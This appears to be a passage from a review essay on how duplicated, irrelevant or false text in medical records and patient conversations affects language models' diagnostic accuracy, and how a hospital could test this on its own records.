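Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes on almost two million patients in one American health system. They counted a word as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated. The median patient's notes totalled 4,285 words, about 40 times the length of an average MedQA question.

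The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, because the collection began in January 2015 and the first notes had few earlier ones to match. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* shows a slower rise, with the median note 47.9% redundant in 2009 and 58.8% in 2018. In 2018, clinicians typed only 29.4% of the text and copied 14.7%, and the rest came from templates.

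None of these figures measures how much of a record is irrelevant. A second copy of a finding adds no evidence, but the finding itself may be decisive. The half of the record that is not duplicated may also contain much that is irrelevant to the current question. The irrelevant share could therefore be well above or below 50%, and it varies with the question.

Copied text can also be wrong. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact*, studied notes from one intensive care unit. The copied share of notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) rose from 42% to 56% between 2017 and 2022. A reviewer checked the copied text in 173 of these notes against orders, test results and medication records, and found errors in 86% of the notes.

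That figure includes 320 omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the treatment plan. The other 201 errors, a little more than one per note, were statements that were wrong or no longer true. In one case, the copied text said the patient had improved and a heart drug was being stopped, but the patient had since got worse and doctors had restarted the drug. A model that ignored every irrelevant sentence could still be misled by statements like these.

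### Retrieved documents

In *Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built MedRGB, an early test of irrelevant documents, from MedQA and three other collections. They retrieved documents for each question, then replaced some with documents drawn at random from those retrieved for other questions. The table shows the percentage of MedQA questions that three models answered correctly when given five documents.

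| Model | No relevant documents | 20% relevant | 60% relevant | All relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.0 | 63.2 | 67.6 | 70.8 |

Accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower when four of the five documents were irrelevant than when all five were relevant. This probably overstates the harm from irrelevant text, because each irrelevant document replaced a relevant one. Ngo and colleagues also let the models answer "Insufficient Information" but counted that answer as wrong. On a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o-mini scored only 9.4% with no relevant documents, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have declined to answer most of them. Declining to answer might be the right response in a hospital.

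Relevant documents did not always help either. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the MedQA questions correctly with no documents and 83.7% with five retrieved for each question. This drop resembles the losses Vishwanath and colleagues found with textbook passages.

### How a record differs from an exam case with an added sentence

One of the vignettes that Al Essa and colleagues gave to medical students describes a 45-year-old lawyer with upper abdominal pain. His history includes an operation for prostate cancer, an ulcer, a divorce, heavy drinking and recent impotence. The diagnosis is cirrhosis of the liver. The impotence seems like an after-effect of the operation or an irrelevant personal detail, but cirrhosis disturbs the sex hormones, and the man's testicles have also shrunk. A reader who hadn't yet thought of the liver would have little reason to treat the impotence as evidence.

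In a real record, relevance is a matter of degree and often becomes clear only after the diagnosis. It was easy to tell whether the parrot in the knee case was relevant because the question listed four possible diagnoses. A doctor starts without such a list, and the current disease classification has about 70,000 codes, according to Xiao and colleagues.

Irrelevant text could do less harm when there are no answer options, since a stray word can no longer match one of them. But a real record also contains possible wrong answers, such as the lawyer's prostate cancer. Much of the noise is also true information about the same patient, so a model cannot dismiss it as being about an aunt or a pet. On the other hand, a patient's old blood tests were not chosen to mislead, unlike the sentences Hong and colleagues chose for MEDQA-TD.

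A patient's record can easily contain redundant information and still lack evidence that a model needs. Adding sentences to an exam question reproduces only the redundancy.

### Real cases and published case reports

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested models on the records of 2,400 real patients who had gone to a Boston emergency department with abdominal pain. Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, diverticulitis or cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and the models had to name the disease without a list of options. Privacy rules kept the researchers from sending the records to OpenAI or Google, so they tested Llama 2 and four models derived from it, all now long out of date. On a sample of 80 patients, the models' average accuracy was 16 to 25 percentage points below that of four hospital doctors.

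The models often did better with less information. Llama 2 Chat was 21.6 points more accurate on pancreatitis when it received only the history and laboratory results than when it received everything, and 18.5 points more accurate on cholecystitis when it received only the history and imaging reports. Changing the order of the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging shifted its accuracy on one disease by up to 18 points.

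Hager and colleagues conclude that the models could not focus on the key facts. However, their experiment did not vary the amount of irrelevant evidence. The full version of each case contained only tests that help to establish the diagnosis or rule out alternatives, so the researchers removed and reordered only relevant evidence. The models may have lost some accuracy because they misread that evidence. When Llama 2 Chat received a test result with its normal range, it recognised high values as high only 50.1% of the time. Doctors also could not get the gains from using a single test in practice, because the best test differed between diseases and they would have to know the disease to choose it.

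*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on ROUNDS-Bench, a set of 468 cases that includes exam-style cases and published case reports. Each model began with the patient's main complaint and had to ask for the history, examination findings and test results. Most models averaged above 50% on the exam-style cases, but average accuracy on the case reports was below 35%.

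Zhan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to irrelevant detail in the case reports, but they did not test whether removing it raises accuracy. Journals tend to publish case reports because the disease or its course was unusual, so these cases might be harder even when summarized without irrelevant detail. Models may also have seen the exam questions in training. The format also withholds some of the irrelevant detail, since a model receives only the parts of the record it requests.

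When the models had to ask for evidence, their accuracy over all the cases was 12.75 points lower than when they received the full case at the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 49.4%. An exam score can therefore overstate how well a model would do in a clinic, even if irrelevant text doesn't reduce its accuracy.

### Patients who ramble, withhold or invent

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play 300 patients who communicate badly. Each patient had two of six problems: forgetting dates, lacking medical vocabulary, hiding things out of shame, being distressed, rambling, or having already diagnosed themselves online. Seven older open models were 15.3 to 24.5 points less accurate with these patients than with clear, cooperative ones, and the conversations were 34% to 55% longer.

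The smallest models lost the most percentage points of accuracy, but the odds of a correct diagnosis fell by nearly the same proportion in small and large models. They fell by 64% for Mistral-7B and 59% for Qwen-2.5-72B, the most accurate model.

Only distress and rambling add irrelevant material, while the other problems mostly make true information vague or hide it. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of the failures to off-topic replies that led the model towards the wrong diseases. If the same share applied to Qwen-2.5-72B's 15.3-point drop, such replies would account for about 7 points. This is a rough guess, since some of those failures might have happened anyway. In their example, a patient with pneumonia rambles about a family trip, and the model pursues infections caught while travelling. A doctor might well ask about the trip too, because travel is a known risk for some kinds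 of pneumonia.

MedDialBench separates these behaviours. In it, Luo and colleagues had five newer models question simulated patients. The table gives the models' average accuracy.

| Patient's behaviour | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8 |
| Incoherent | 81.2 |
| Withholds information | 68.9 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5 |
| Invents symptoms and is incoherent | 40.9 |

Of these, incoherent speech is the closest to irrelevant evidence. The incoherent patients gave long answers that revealed slightly more of the useful facts, which may have made up for the confusion. Missing or misleading evidence caused the larger losses in accuracy.

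The last row is more worrying. Incoherence did not reduce accuracy when the patient was truthful, but it reduced accuracy by a further 15.6 points when the patient was also inventing symptoms. Irrelevant text that has no effect in an accurate record could therefore reduce accuracy in one that also contains false statements, as many of the intensive care notes do. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were only 85 cases, but tests that add only irrelevant sentences would not detect it.

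Doctors also find such patients difficult. The review *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* describes an experiment in which 25 doctors watched recorded consultations. The doctors were more likely to miss key information when two complications, such as limited English and strong emotion, occurred together.

### How doctors and trainees compare

In *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025), 36 physician trainees, mostly advanced medical students, answered exam-style questions and then labelled every sentence of the case as highly relevant, slightly relevant or irrelevant. The researchers kept only the highly relevant sentences in 1,300 cases and tested four models on the shortened versions. GPT-4o also labelled the sentences, so the researchers could compare its labels with the trainees'.

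| Source of questions | GPT-4o on full cases (%) | Change with trainees' deletions | Change with GPT-4o's own deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a general exam collection | 95.6 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| *JAMA* cases | 68.5 | +10.2 | +10.4 |
| Medbullets | 74.5 | +9.6 | +8.6 |
| MedXpertQA | 16.4 | +24.8 | +8.8 |

Hao and colleagues write that the trainees' deletions raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 39.3% to 73.0%. However, the scores in the table give an overall starting accuracy of 60.7%, so 39.3% appears to be the starting error rate. The real gain is about 12 points, which is still large. A third of it came from the *JAMA* cases and about half from MedXpertQA, where each question has ten options and GPT-4o started only a little above guessing.

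These gains do not measure how much irrelevant sentences alone harm a model, because the deleted text also included slightly relevant sentences, which might help rule out other diagnoses. Hao and colleagues also used labels only from trainees who had chosen the right answer. Someone who has already made the diagnosis can keep the sentences that support it and drop those that suggest something else, so that the shortened case hints at the answer. Doctors cannot filter a patient's record this way before they have made a diagnosis.

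GPT-4o's own deletions are more informative because it wasn't given the answer. They helped about as much as the trainees' deletions on three of the four sources, even though GPT-4o's labels matched the trainees' less than half the time. This fits Hong and colleagues' finding that removing a distractor works better than labelling it and leaving it in place.

Deletion also did some harm. After the trainees' deletions, models wrongly answered between 1.6% and 18.5% of the questions they had answered correctly from the full case, depending on the model and the source. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but the rest would result from over-filtering.

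The trainees also improved when they answered 248 of the shortened questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had kept only questions that trainees had answered correctly.

Doctors can be distracted too. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 residents diagnosed 12 cases with and without the kind of striking finding that Al Essa and colleagues later used with students. On the complex cases, the residents gave the correct diagnosis 43% of the time without the finding, 18% when it came near the beginning and 36% when it came near the end. The difference between 43% and 36% was not statistically significant.

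The doctors' accuracy fell by 25 points, more than most models' did in the experiments with added sentences. The comparison is unfair to the doctors, though, because a finding like the lawyer's earlier prostate cancer is a better reason to suspect a disease than a remark about a parrot.

The position of the finding also had the opposite effect on people and models. The residents did worst when it came at the beginning, as did the students in Al Essa and colleagues' study, whereas Hong and colleagues' models did worst with a distractor at the end. The students spent 11% less time per word when the striking finding came first, which suggests that they settled on a diagnosis early and skimmed the rest. A language model processes every word, so it cannot skim like this. Doctors and models may therefore make mistakes on different cases. If so, each could be a useful check on the other, though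 none of these experiments tested that.

### What a 2-point drop would mean for 10,000 patients

Suppose a model diagnoses 90% of exam cases correctly, and 88% after researchers add irrelevant sentences. At those rates, it would make 1,200 wrong diagnoses among 10,000 patients instead of 1,000. But this calculation assumes that the hospital's patients, records and way of using the model all match the test.

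The hospital's patients may be harder to diagnose than the exam cases. In the exam, the added sentences lowered the odds of a correct answer from 9 to about 7.3, a fall of 19%. If the model diagnosed only 65% of the hospital's patients correctly from clean records, the same fall in the odds would lower its accuracy to about 60%, causing almost 480 extra errors rather than 200.

The records may also contain more or less distracting text than the test did. If only a quarter of them contained anything as distracting as the test sentences, the 200 extra errors would fall to about 50. If a typical record contained several such sentences, or combined them with false statements, the number could be much higher. The number also depends on how the hospital uses the model. If a doctor reviewed every diagnosis and caught half of the original 200 extra errors, 100 would remain.

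A hospital that measures the model's accuracy on its own records does not need to add these errors to the result, because the records already contain their usual noise. The drop is useful for predicting performance from an exam score and for deciding whether cleaning up the records is worth the effort.

### What a hospital could test on its own records

A hospital could start with past patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed by an operation, a biopsy or the course of events. It would have to cut off each record at the point where the model would have been used and remove any text that reveals the diagnosis. For example, Hager and colleagues kept the findings section of each imaging report but left out the conclusions, which often named the disease.

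The hospital could then give the model two versions of each record, one complete and one without the exact duplicates, which Steinkamp and colleagues' ten-word rule would find automatically. Removing a second copy takes away no facts, so a change in accuracy would show the effect of the repetition and the extra length. The hospital would need to handle dates carefully, because the latest copy of a sentence may be the only sign that a doctor still considered it true. A third version could leave out old reports that clinicians had judged irrelevant without knowing the final diagnosis.

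Running the complete version twice would show how often answers change by chance. A small trial would probably miss a 2-point difference. If cleaning the record changed 4% of the answers from wrong to right and 2% from right to wrong, the hospital would need about 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. It could look for larger effects in groups where they seem most likely, such as patients with very long records or several earlier diagnoses.

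*From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper about using intensive care notes in AI systems, recommends reporting how similar consecutive notes are and how much of each comes from a template. It also suggests that systems give heavily duplicated notes less weight or exclude them, and that researchers report how often this exclusion happens. A hospital that followed this advice would need to check what happened to the patients whose notes the system excluded, since the sickest patients may have the longest and most repetitive records.

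The test set should also include patients whose diagnosis depended on a detail that looked unimportant at first, like the lawyer's impotence, to catch any filter that deletes too much. Finally, doctors should diagnose a sample of the same records with and without the model's suggestion, because the hospital needs to know whether the model improves their decisions, which its accuracy on the records alone doesn't show.
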